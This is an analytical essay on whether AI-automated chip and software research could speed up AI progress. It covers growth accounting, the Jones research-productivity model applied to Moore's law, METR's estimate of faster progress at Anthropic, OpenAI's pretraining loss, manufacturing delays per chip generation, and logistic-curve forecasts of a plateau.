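Doubling only the compute makes progress 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45), and doubling only the labour makes it 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). Doubling both doubles the rate. The exponents are rough, and Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence on how much experiments limit progress. In a similar calculation, *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and larger training runs and more data also contribute to progress.

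More compute can certainly run more copies of a model. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, even if spending on chips stops growing. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. How much research the extra copies would add is much less certain. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a human company with 50 times as many workers would get only about 3.2 times as much done, but AI copies might coordinate better or worse than people.

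There is good evidence that longer reasoning improves AI capability, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four capability measures rose faster after reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. They scored higher immediately, and their scores then improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. Developers also increased reinforcement learning and inference compute over the same few months, so longer reasoning may explain only part of the improvement.

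The three Epoch AI measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had too little early data to rule out a change. WeirdML V2 gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Chip design looks more like the first three measures because simulators can check answers. But an agent that has to wait hours for each simulation also gets few attempts, which makes chip design a little like WeirdML V2.

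### How much growth comes from better chips

Genewein and colleagues' yearly growth factors for compute per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency multiply to slightly more than the tenfold total they give:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

On a logarithmic scale, improvements in hardware performance per dollar account for about 17 percent of the growth (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 11.25 = 0.405 ÷ 2.420), spending for 38 percent and algorithms for 45 percent.

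If AI-assisted design doubled the pace of hardware progress, chips would make two years of gains in one. The hardware factor would rise from 1.5 to 2.25 (1.5²), but annual growth in effective compute would rise only from 11-fold to about 17-fold. The table compares this with doubling the pace of each of the other factors.

| What improves twice as fast | Growth of effective compute per year | Time for a thousandfold increase |
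|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11-fold | 2.9 years |
| Hardware per dollar (2.25-fold a year) | 17-fold | 2.4 years |
| Spending (6.25-fold a year) | 28-fold | 2.1 years |
| Algorithms (9-fold a year) | 34-fold | 2.0 years |

Doubling the pace of hardware progress makes a thousandfold increase arrive about five months sooner. If the other factors stayed the same, compute per dollar would have to grow 7.5-fold a year for hardware to supply half of all growth.

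The 17 percent figure depends on the growth estimates used. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, which would cut hardware's share to 13 percent. The 1.7-fold growth in spending implied by Epoch AI's recent sales data would instead raise that share to 20 percent.

The three factors are also not fully independent. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that some algorithms help more in larger training runs. He gives a made-up example in which one method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a very large run four times as efficient. Part of what looks like better software would then depend on having more compute. Davidson guesses that the effect on the usual measurements is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, before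 the scale of training has changed much.

Better chips also let labs run more experiments, and the growth accounting counts the resulting gains as software progress. In Tadepalli's model, a chip that doubled the compute available for experiments would make software progress 1.37 times as fast. Threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency would become about 4.5-fold (3^1.37), at least until further improvements became harder to find. That indirect gain would make the year's growth about 1.5 times as large, roughly the same as the direct gain from squaring the hardware factor for a year. Hardware's low share in the accounting therefore doesn't prove that better chips would have little effect.

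### What six orders of magnitude would buy

Forethought estimates that the six orders of magnitude of effective compute available from better chips would produce about two jumps in capability, each as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One jump therefore takes about three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold increase.

At a growth rate of 11.25-fold a year, each jump takes 2.9 years, close to the gap between GPT-3's release in mid-2020 and GPT-4's in March 2023. At 1.5-fold a year, better chips alone would take 17 years to produce each jump, or 8.5 years if they improved twice as fast. The two orders of magnitude that Forethought expects from current chip technology would provide only about two-thirds of a jump.

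This conversion assumes that the recent relationship between effective compute and capability will continue far beyond the range anyone has tested. It also treats a thousandfold gain in compute as equal to a thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Larger training runs need suitable data, which compute alone doesn't provide, although Genewein and colleagues think models could generate much of it by working in simulations and the real world. The six orders of magnitude come from a limit on energy per operation, so they become extra compute only if companies can afford enough of the efficient chips to use the same amount of power.

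According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The models became much more capable over that time, mainly through reasoning and reinforcement learning. A thousandfold increase in effective compute may therefore have very different effects depending on where developers use it, and "two jumps" is best read as a rough size rather than a forecast of particular abilities.

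### Anthropic's faster pace

The best evidence on recent acceleration comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

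METR based this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

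METR guesses that AI's help with research causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors had more influence in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. This suggests that the cause is software. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

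Anthropic reported that each contributor merges eight times as much code per day as before AI. From this figure, Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done. The company as a whole speeds up less, because writing code faster doesn't give it more compute for experiments.

Tadepalli's objection to the 80 percent starts from that shortage of compute. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, which is budgeted separately. If labour and experiment compute grew by the same factor, then under Tadepalli's exponents, labour would account for 55 percent of the combined gain, which would reduce METR's 80 percent to 44. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. On this view,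 the number of chips mattered much more than METR's estimate suggests, even though AI's success created part of the demand for them.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. This would still be mostly a software change, but it would be a one-off for each company and little evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

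This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with the eightfold rise in merged code, unless most of that code contributed little to better models. Both causes could be contributing, and data from 2027 should help to separate them. A pace that settles at the new rate would favour the one-off explanation, while a further rise would favour AI's help with research.

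### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in prediction underlies most other advances in AI.

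If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the average (geometric mean) probability that its models assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year before February and at an annual rate of about 17 percent afterwards, though the new trend covers less than a year. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports worries that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, but doubts that measurement problems explain the pattern.

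The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary cause in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply that research all at once and use compute it previously couldn't use well. The next large step came five or six months later, which left enough time for another major training run of three to four months.

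According to gw, the sudden improvement came from human research and a large number of chips. This explanation fits the data well because it accounts for both the long flat period and the steep fall in loss. If it is right, the fall will slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. OpenAI's next internal model has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the slowdown had not begun by November.

The faster fall in loss also hasn't produced an equally sharp rise in general capability scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model could partly make up for weaker pretraining by reasoning more effectively. If so, loss overstates how much the overall pace of progress changed in 2026, and the benefit of a larger training run depends on how well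 the model uses inference compute.

### More chips or better ones

Google gives compute a larger role. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Google credited more compute and organisational investment for its Gemini 4 Argon model scoring above the company's trend. In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile without Google's data.

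"More compute" can mean more chips or better ones, and Google did not say which. Broadcom's TPU shipments suggest a rough split. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of chips shipped rose about 65 percent and the average computing power per chip rose about 20 percent. On a logarithmic scale, almost three-quarters of the growth came from the number of chips. These chips probably arrived too late to train Argon, but earlier growth may have been split similarly.

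The growth accounting gives a rough limit on what better chips could have contributed directly to progress across the industry. Performance per dollar has roughly doubled each year since buyers began moving to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in mid-2024. Replacing the usual hardware factor of 1.5 with 2 raises yearly growth in effective compute from 11.25-fold to 15-fold. If capability scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, progress becomes about 1.12 times as fast. It becomes about 1.3 times as fast if the baseline is instead the 6 percent yearly growth in performance per dollar before mid-2024. To double the pace of progress from the 1.5 baseline, hardware would have had to improve 17-fold a year while the other factors kept growing at the same rates.

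Better chips could therefore explain a modest part of the acceleration, plus whatever they added by making experiments cheaper. The chip technology loop can have contributed almost nothing, because agents able to design a whole accelerator appeared only in 2026, and no data centre was yet known to be running a chip they had designed.

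## Whether each round of the loop is faster than the last

If AI took over chip research, and chips kept responding to research effort as they have since 1971, each doubling of performance would take less research time than the one before. Chips have become steadily harder to improve, but better chips could run more AI researchers, and their number would grow much faster than the difficulty. Manufacturing would limit this acceleration because it adds months to every round, however fast the research goes.

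### The growth model

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to chips, it is:

(1/A) dA/dt = c A^(−b) I^m

A is chip performance, I is research input (such as the number of researchers), and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The left side is the growth rate of performance, the fraction by which chips improve each year.

The exponent b measures how much harder chips become to improve as they get better. With b = 0.2, each doubling of performance cuts its growth rate by 13 percent if the team stays the same size (2^−0.2 = 0.87). The exponent m measures how much extra researchers help. With m = 1, twice as many researchers improve chips twice as fast, and with a lower m the speedup is smaller.

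The ratio m/b is the returns to research, r. If performance and research input both grow at steady rates, the left side of the equation is constant, so A^(−b) I^m must be constant too. This requires performance to grow m/b times as fast as research input. If r is 5, performance doubles five times each time research input doubles. Under steady growth, total research to date grows at the same rate as yearly research, so either measure gives the same r.

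To turn the equation into a feedback loop, suppose that AI does all the research and that companies always give it the same share of their compute. Chips with twice the performance then run twice as many AI researchers, so I = kA for some constant k:

(1/A) dA/dt = c k^m A^(m−b)

If m is larger than b, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as chips improve. If m is smaller than b, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls, though chips keep improving. Solving the equation shows that each doubling takes 2^(b−m) times as long as the last. For example, if m = 1 and b = 2, r is 0.5. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes four and the third takes eight.

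*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives human population growth as a real example of r above 1. More people could farm more land and also had more ideas for farming it better. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. That acceleration has ended, since the next doubling will take longer than 40 years if it happens at all.

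### Two readings of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much research this doubling took. They divided the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could hire. Between 1971 and 2014, that number rose 18-fold while the pace of doubling stayed the same. Each researcher therefore contributed about 6.8 percent less to the growth rate every year.

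Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas for better chips have become much harder to find. But the same figures also give a high r. In 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times, while an 18-fold rise in research is only about 4.2 doublings:

21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5

Bloom and colleagues get the same value using a different method. They assume m = 1 and divide the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in transistors, which gives b = 7/35 = 0.2, so r is again 5. Davidson and colleagues also use an r of about 5 for chips, although they measure performance in FLOP per dollar.

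The two readings differ only in how the number of researchers changes. With b = 0.2, a team of fixed size takes 1.15 times as long to achieve each doubling as the one before. After 21 doublings, the next takes 18 times as long as the first (2^(0.2 × 21) = 18.4), so the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up the pace. In the feedback loop, each doubling of performance would double the number of AI researchers, but an increase of only 15 percent would be enough to offset the added difficulty. Each doubling would therefore happen 1.74 times as fast as the one before (2 ÷ 1.15).

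Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a 2017 comment on the working paper, questions whether the rise in research effort is surprising. By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since 1970, and the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers as the first. That is a small increase in effort for such a large gain, and it is surprising only if one expected a fixed number of researchers to sustain exponential growth forever.

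How fast the loop accelerates depends on m as well as r. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two years and that manufacture takes no time. The last column gives the total time for an endless series of doublings, each shorter than the last.

| m | b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Total time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 4.0 years |
| 1 | 0.2 | 57% | 4.7 years |
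| 0.75 | 0.15 | 66% | 5.9 years |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 85% | 13.0 years |

The top row is the speed explosion that Chalmers describes, in which chips never become harder to improve. The second row adds the difficulty that Bloom and colleagues measured, which delays the end of the series by only about eight months. The third uses m = 0.75, which Bloom and colleagues assume in a check on their result. The bottom row uses the exponent of 0.3 that Greenblatt and Lifland in effect assume for large research teams. Although r is 5 in all three lower rows, the total ranges from under five years to 13, so a loop with high returns can still be slow if many AI researchers mostly get in each other's way.

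Performance would not become infinite after 4.7 years, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects such models to hold up to that point. The models can still be useful if they describe growth over a wide range before it levels off.

Chips are also an exceptional case, because transistor density has the lowest b of all the fields for which Bloom and colleagues could estimate it. For the whole US economy b is 3.4, so r is about 0.3, and for corn yields b is 4.5 to 7.2, depending on which research they count. A loop with returns like those would fade quickly. Even so, research productivity in chips fell so far because demand for chips made it worth hiring ever more researchers, and each improvement made the next one slightly harder.

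### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that its defenders rely on growth assumptions they have not supported. One of his reasons for doubt, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, is that innovations become harder to find, with Moore's law as the example.

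Falling research productivity doesn't settle whether each round is faster, because the loop also increases the number of researchers. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, that increase far outweighs the fall in productivity. This weakens Thorstad's argument but doesn't refute it, because he counts diminishing returns as only one of several reasons for doubt and puts the burden of evidence on those who predict an explosion.

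Thorstad also disputes an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls the difficulty of improving a system its "recalcitrance". Bostrom supposed that a system's intelligence might double every 18 months under constant effort, as Moore's law seemed to suggest for hardware. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls in proportion as the system improves. According to a separate *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad argues that hardware gains have brought diminishing returns in intelligence, so recalcitrance has been rising.

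Bostrom's assumption is too optimistic for chips, because the effort behind Moore's law was not constant. He in effect sets b to 0 in the growth model, but the measured value is 0.2. As the table shows, this correction changes little as long as researchers work well together, and the chip record still supports acceleration.

Thorstad's point about intelligence is harder to assess because it depends on how intelligence is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Each equal gain in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

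A chip loop can also avoid this problem, because it could speed up without any AI becoming more intelligent. The claim that the loop speeds up is therefore easier to defend than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, but it is also weaker. Chips that improve faster and faster for a few years would not by themselves produce an AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and Thorstad's demand for evidence still applies to that stronger claim.

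### How far the estimate of 5 can be trusted

An r of 5 is an average over 43 years in which people did the research. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call dividing one growth rate by another a rough method and say it is often unclear which inputs to count. In the chip data, research effort rose between 8-fold (an r of 7.2) and 26-fold (an r of 4.6), depending on how Bloom and colleagues treat companies that also do other research. If only Intel is counted, effort rose 347-fold and r is about 2.5, but this mostly reflects Intel's growth into a giant from a tiny company with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

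Even large errors of this kind would leave r above 1, because r would be 1 only if the true research input had grown as much as the number of transistors, about three million-fold. The more serious question is whether AI could supply the inputs that produced this growth in transistors.

Davidson and colleagues assume that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to chip research, and that laboratories, equipment and materials make up the rest. If AI expands only the thinking, r falls from 5 to 3 (5 × 0.6). r would fall below 1 only if thinking made up less than a fifth of the inputs. A share that low is hard to believe for chip logic design, though less so for lithography.

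This calculation assumes that more thinking can partly replace equipment. If extra thinking helps little without more equipment, the loop would improve chips only as fast as companies could build laboratories, regardless of the past value of r.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes a related objection that applies even to pure thinking. In the standard model, enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. But no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several improvements in turn. Trammell adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. This limit rises as tools for dividing and recombining the work improve. An accurate simulator is one such tool, since it lets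 engineers test many changes at once.

If these tools improve at least as fast as research input grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself, the loop still accelerates, but less. If they can support no more than ordinary exponential growth, AI raises the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising. We can't tell from Moore's law which of these would happen, because the research effort behind it grew only about 7 percent a year, slowly enough for managers and tools to keep up, while an AI workforce could grow by that much in a week.

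Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping. Chip design would suit this experiment well. A company could have groups of ten, 100 and 1,000 agents try to make the same accelerator faster, with enough simulators for all of them, and measure each group's gain after a week. Nobody has a direct estimate of m for AI researchers now, and this experiment would provide one.

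Past gains also came with a growing market. Rising sales paid for research, new fabs and better machines, but Bloom and colleagues count only the research. Advances in other sciences may also have helped. All of these grew fairly smoothly over the same decades, so their effects are very hard to separate. Erdil and colleagues found that in many fields no measure of research input explains progress significantly better than assuming that research has no effect. Nobody believes research had no effect on chips, but part of what looks like a high return to research could be a return to building larger factories.

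The market could instead become part of the feedback. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. For chips, AI companies' revenue could pay for the laboratories and machines that AI researchers need, but the money would help only as fast as suppliers could deliver them.

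Returns will also fall as chips approach physical limits. The 21 doublings on record happened while those limits were far away, and the roughly hundredfold gain left for today's type of transistor amounts to only 6.6 more doublings. With an r of 5 and m = 1, the model would complete them in 4.6 years, compared with 13 years at a steady two years each. If r drops below 1 halfway through, the later doublings would slow down again, and the acceleration might amount to three or four unusually quick generations of chips.

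### Forethought's odds

Davidson and colleagues, writing for Forethought, put the chance that the chip technology loop accelerates by itself at very roughly 65 percent. They start from the r of 5 and cut it to 3 because AI supplies only the thinking. They then double it to 6 because better chips can train more capable AI as well as run more of it. They lower this to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, then by a further unstated amount because chip experts think the current technology is near its limits. They judge the result to be still comfortably above 1.

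The doubling from 3 to 6 is the weakest step. It depends on a model trained with twice the compute doing at least twice as much useful research per operation. That may be true of some kinds of research, but no one has shown it for chips, where the model would need to improve at circuits and materials. Without that step, the 4 would be about 2. That still points to acceleration, but it would take much less to bring it below 1.

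The 65 percent is their judgement of how likely r is to be above 1 after all these corrections, not a calculation from a distribution of possible values for r. It leaves out regulation and other human obstacles, so they expect the overall chance to be lower. Given how much depends on the share of thinking and on whether AI researchers can work in parallel, 65 percent seems fair for the research side of the loop.

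For software alone, they give about 50 percent. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* has its best data for the chess program Stockfish, with an r of 0.83 and a standard error of 0.15. Estimates for other software include 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After adjusting for capability gains and limited experiments, Davidson and colleagues cite a central figure of 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such estimates rest on weak data and poorly specified models.

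With both loops running, the odds of acceleration rise to about 75 percent. The amount of AI research depends on chip performance multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add up. When research input grows by 1 percent, chips and software each improve by their own r percent. If the two values of r add up to more than 1, these improvements raise research input by more than another 1 percent, and growth accelerates. For example, if r were 0.6 for both, growth would fade with either loop alone but accelerate with both running.

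The estimate is only 75 percent because Davidson and colleagues expect the two loops to succeed or fail for the same reasons. For example, both become weaker if extra intelligence turns out to help little with research. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them accelerated alone would be 82.5 percent (1 − 0.35 × 0.5), even before counting cases where they succeed only together. Adding robots that build fabs raises Davidson and colleagues' estimate from 75 percent to about 90 percent.

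Davidson and colleagues call progress "accelerating" if each equal step in capability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. A loop could meet that definition and still take decades. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software and chip research are not enough to accelerate progress by themselves. Progress speeds up only once robots are also building factories, starting from about the pace of 2020 to 2024.

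### Nine months of manufacture in every round

The odds apply only to the research, but AI can't use a better chip until someone has made it. Suppose that each round doubles chip performance, and that research takes 24 months in the first round, then 17, 12 and 8 as AI gets faster. Each research time is about 0.7 times the last, as the growth model predicts for an r of 5 and an m of about 0.6. Suppose also that manufacturing always takes nine months. That is optimistic for a new design, although a customer was running early samples of NVIDIA's Rubin nine months after tape-out.

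| Round | Research | Manufacture | Total | Growth in performance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 9 months | 33 months | 1.29-fold |
| 2 | 17 months | 9 months | 26 months | 1.38-fold |
| 3 | 12 months | 9 months | 21 months | 1.49-fold |
| 4 | 8 months | 9 months | 17 months | 1.63-fold |

Research becomes three times as fast over the four rounds, but a full round becomes only 1.9 times as fast. Manufacturing grows from 27 percent of the first round's time to 53 percent of the fourth's. The four rounds take 97 months, and chips then improve only slightly faster than the 1.49-fold annual improvement in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025.

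If manufacturing took no time, each round would last only as long as its research. Those times would shrink towards zero, and infinitely many rounds would take about 80 months in total. But manufacturing takes nine months, so no round can be shorter than that. Even if research became instantaneous, performance could double at most once every nine months, or grow about 2.5-fold a year. If the delay were 14 months, as the plans for Jalapeño suggest, the limit would be 1.8-fold a year.

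Ord proves a general version of this. He calls the time for one trip round a feedback loop its generation time. Growth can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for them all to fit. If it can't fall below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds fit, and each adds a finite amount, so growth stays finite.

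But growth can keep accelerating without a singularity, in which it would become infinite in a finite time. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, then 20, then 30. Someone using the standard equation might predict a singularity, although the pattern could continue indefinitely without one. Ord finds it quite plausible that each round brings the same proportional gain. In that case, growth might accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, continue as a fast but steady exponential once that time can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

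The gain per round need not stay the same, though. When research is fast and manufacture slow, a company would do better to make each step larger. In the fourth round, it could have the AI keep improving the design after the first doubling instead of sending the design to the fab. The second doubling would take about 8.7 months on the same chips, a little longer than the first because the design would be slightly harder to improve. With nine months of manufacture, performance would quadruple in about 26 months, whereas two separate rounds would take about 32. But nobody would have tested the intermediate chip, so an early mistake could spoil both steps.

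### Overlapping generations and software

Chip companies already start designing the next generation before the last one is back from the fab. In the example, AI could start designing the second chip as soon as the first reached tape-out, running on the old chips for nine months and on the new ones after that. With m at about 0.6, research on chips with half the performance goes at about 65 percent of the speed. Nine months of work on the old chips would therefore accomplish as much as 5.8 months on the new ones.

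The wait for the fab would then add 3.2 months to each round instead of nine. The first new chip would arrive after 33 months and the next three at intervals of about 20, 15 and 11 months, so the fourth would be ready after 80 months instead of 97. By then performance would be growing about 2.1-fold a year, well above the recent trend. This is a large gain from a change in scheduling, but each design would have to start without measurements from the previous chip.

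If chip generations overlapped more, new chips could come out less than nine months apart. Several generations would be in the fab at once, and the AI designing the newest chip would run on chips two or three generations old. Ord shows that such a delay still allows faster-than-exponential growth but rules out a singularity, because research speed at any time depends on chips designed at least nine months earlier.

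Nine months may not be a permanent minimum either. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, within days, which shows that physics allows some kinds of computing hardware to multiply that fast. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and general-purpose chips may take longer to make. No known manufacturing method comes close to that speed, so this matters only for a much later stage of the loop.

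Software progress would change the example sooner. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, the same chips could do 2.3 times as much AI work after nine months (3^0.75), a larger gain than the new chip would bring. Over the 33 months of the first round, the gain would be about 20-fold. If that meant 20 times as many AI researchers, the second chip would need under three months of research instead of 17, and manufacturing would take more than three-quarters of the second round.

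In that case software would drive most of the acceleration, and the chip loop would mainly add a doubling of compute each time a new generation arrived. But software progress could itself depend on those doublings. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because researchers need better hardware to try more demanding algorithms. If so, software progress would slow during each wait for new chips, and the nine months in the fab would limit both loops.

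## Whether AI progress will level off, and whether that takes an international agreement

AI progress will level off eventually because chips and electricity supplies have physical limits, but the data so far can't show when. If software gains ran out first, better chips could restart progress, and the countries that make them could manage that through ordinary trade. Deliberately holding AI at a given level for more than a few months would probably take an agreement between the United States and China, because a company or country that stopped would want proof that its rivals had stopped too.

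### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential, is steepest in the middle and then flattens into a plateau. Its most common form is the logistic curve:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h is the quantity of interest, K is its ceiling and r is the early growth rate. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, t₀, when h is half of K. After that, each year adds less than the one before.

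Before the inflection point, a logistic curve is hard to tell from an exponential one. The percentage gap between them equals the percentage of its ceiling that the logistic curve has reached, so at 1 percent of the ceiling it is 1 percent below the exponential. Measurements of AI have errors much larger than 1 percent. The table gives an example in which AI can do one-hour tasks today and the length of task it can do doubles every seven months at first.

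| Ceiling | After one year | After four years | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 3.2 hours | 54 hours | 93 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 3.3 hours | 104 hours | 555 hours |
| None | 3.3 hours | 116 hours | 1,248 hours |

After a year, the three curves differ by about 2 percent, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. After four years, the lower ceiling is obvious, but the curve with the higher ceiling would still be hard to tell from the curve with no ceiling.

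### A plateau that did not arrive

METR tracks AI progress by task length, the time human experts need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. It found that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's data for 15 leading models. They put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper appeared, and argued that the data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

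A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this fit implies that task length could never more than double from its June 2025 level. On METR's trend, task length would have doubled by January 2026. The fit also depended on very little evidence of a slowdown, since only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection point.

The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the gap is partly due to how the two teams measured error. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in task length, so the few recent models with long task lengths dominate the result. METR fitted the logarithm of task length, which gives a 20 percent miss the same weight for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also had too few models to set some aside for testing the curves.

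The second model from Ge and colleagues, which has a clearer explanation behind it, multiplies the contributions of two technologies, base language models and reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. In the fitted version, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its inflection point in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered sigmoids keeps growing quickly until the last of them has passed its inflection point. If the model is right, progress looked exponential because reasoning began to improve quickly just as base models slowed down, and progress will level off unless another breakthrough follows. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

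Replying in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander agrees that no process can grow forever but points out that this doesn't show when growth will end. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the same of solar installations, years before either trend changed. Alexander puts the logistic fit at the top of his list of such mistakes because the next model released did not follow the curve.

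Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025 and the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 also count against an inflection point in mid-2025, although neither measures task length. The model with two technologies is harder to refute, because its supporters can add a third technology to explain the latest gains. But they can then use it to predict when progress will level off only if someone can predict breakthroughs.

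When nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. He counts seven years of rapid AI progress since 2019. Assuming a Pareto distribution, a standard choice for this rule, the chance that the trend ends within two more years is:

2 / (7 + 2) = 22%

The rule's answer depends heavily on the start date. Counting from the first reasoning model in September 2024 gives about 47 percent. The rule is a useful check on anyone who is sure that progress is or isn't about to stop, but it can't replace knowledge of the causes.

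The causes of levelling off are better understood for aircraft speed. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets took over in turn, each improving until it neared its limits. According to Astral Codex Ten, the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because neither governments nor companies wanted to pay for a successor to the ramjet. AI progress could level off for the same reason, well below any physical limit.

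### How chips could end a lull

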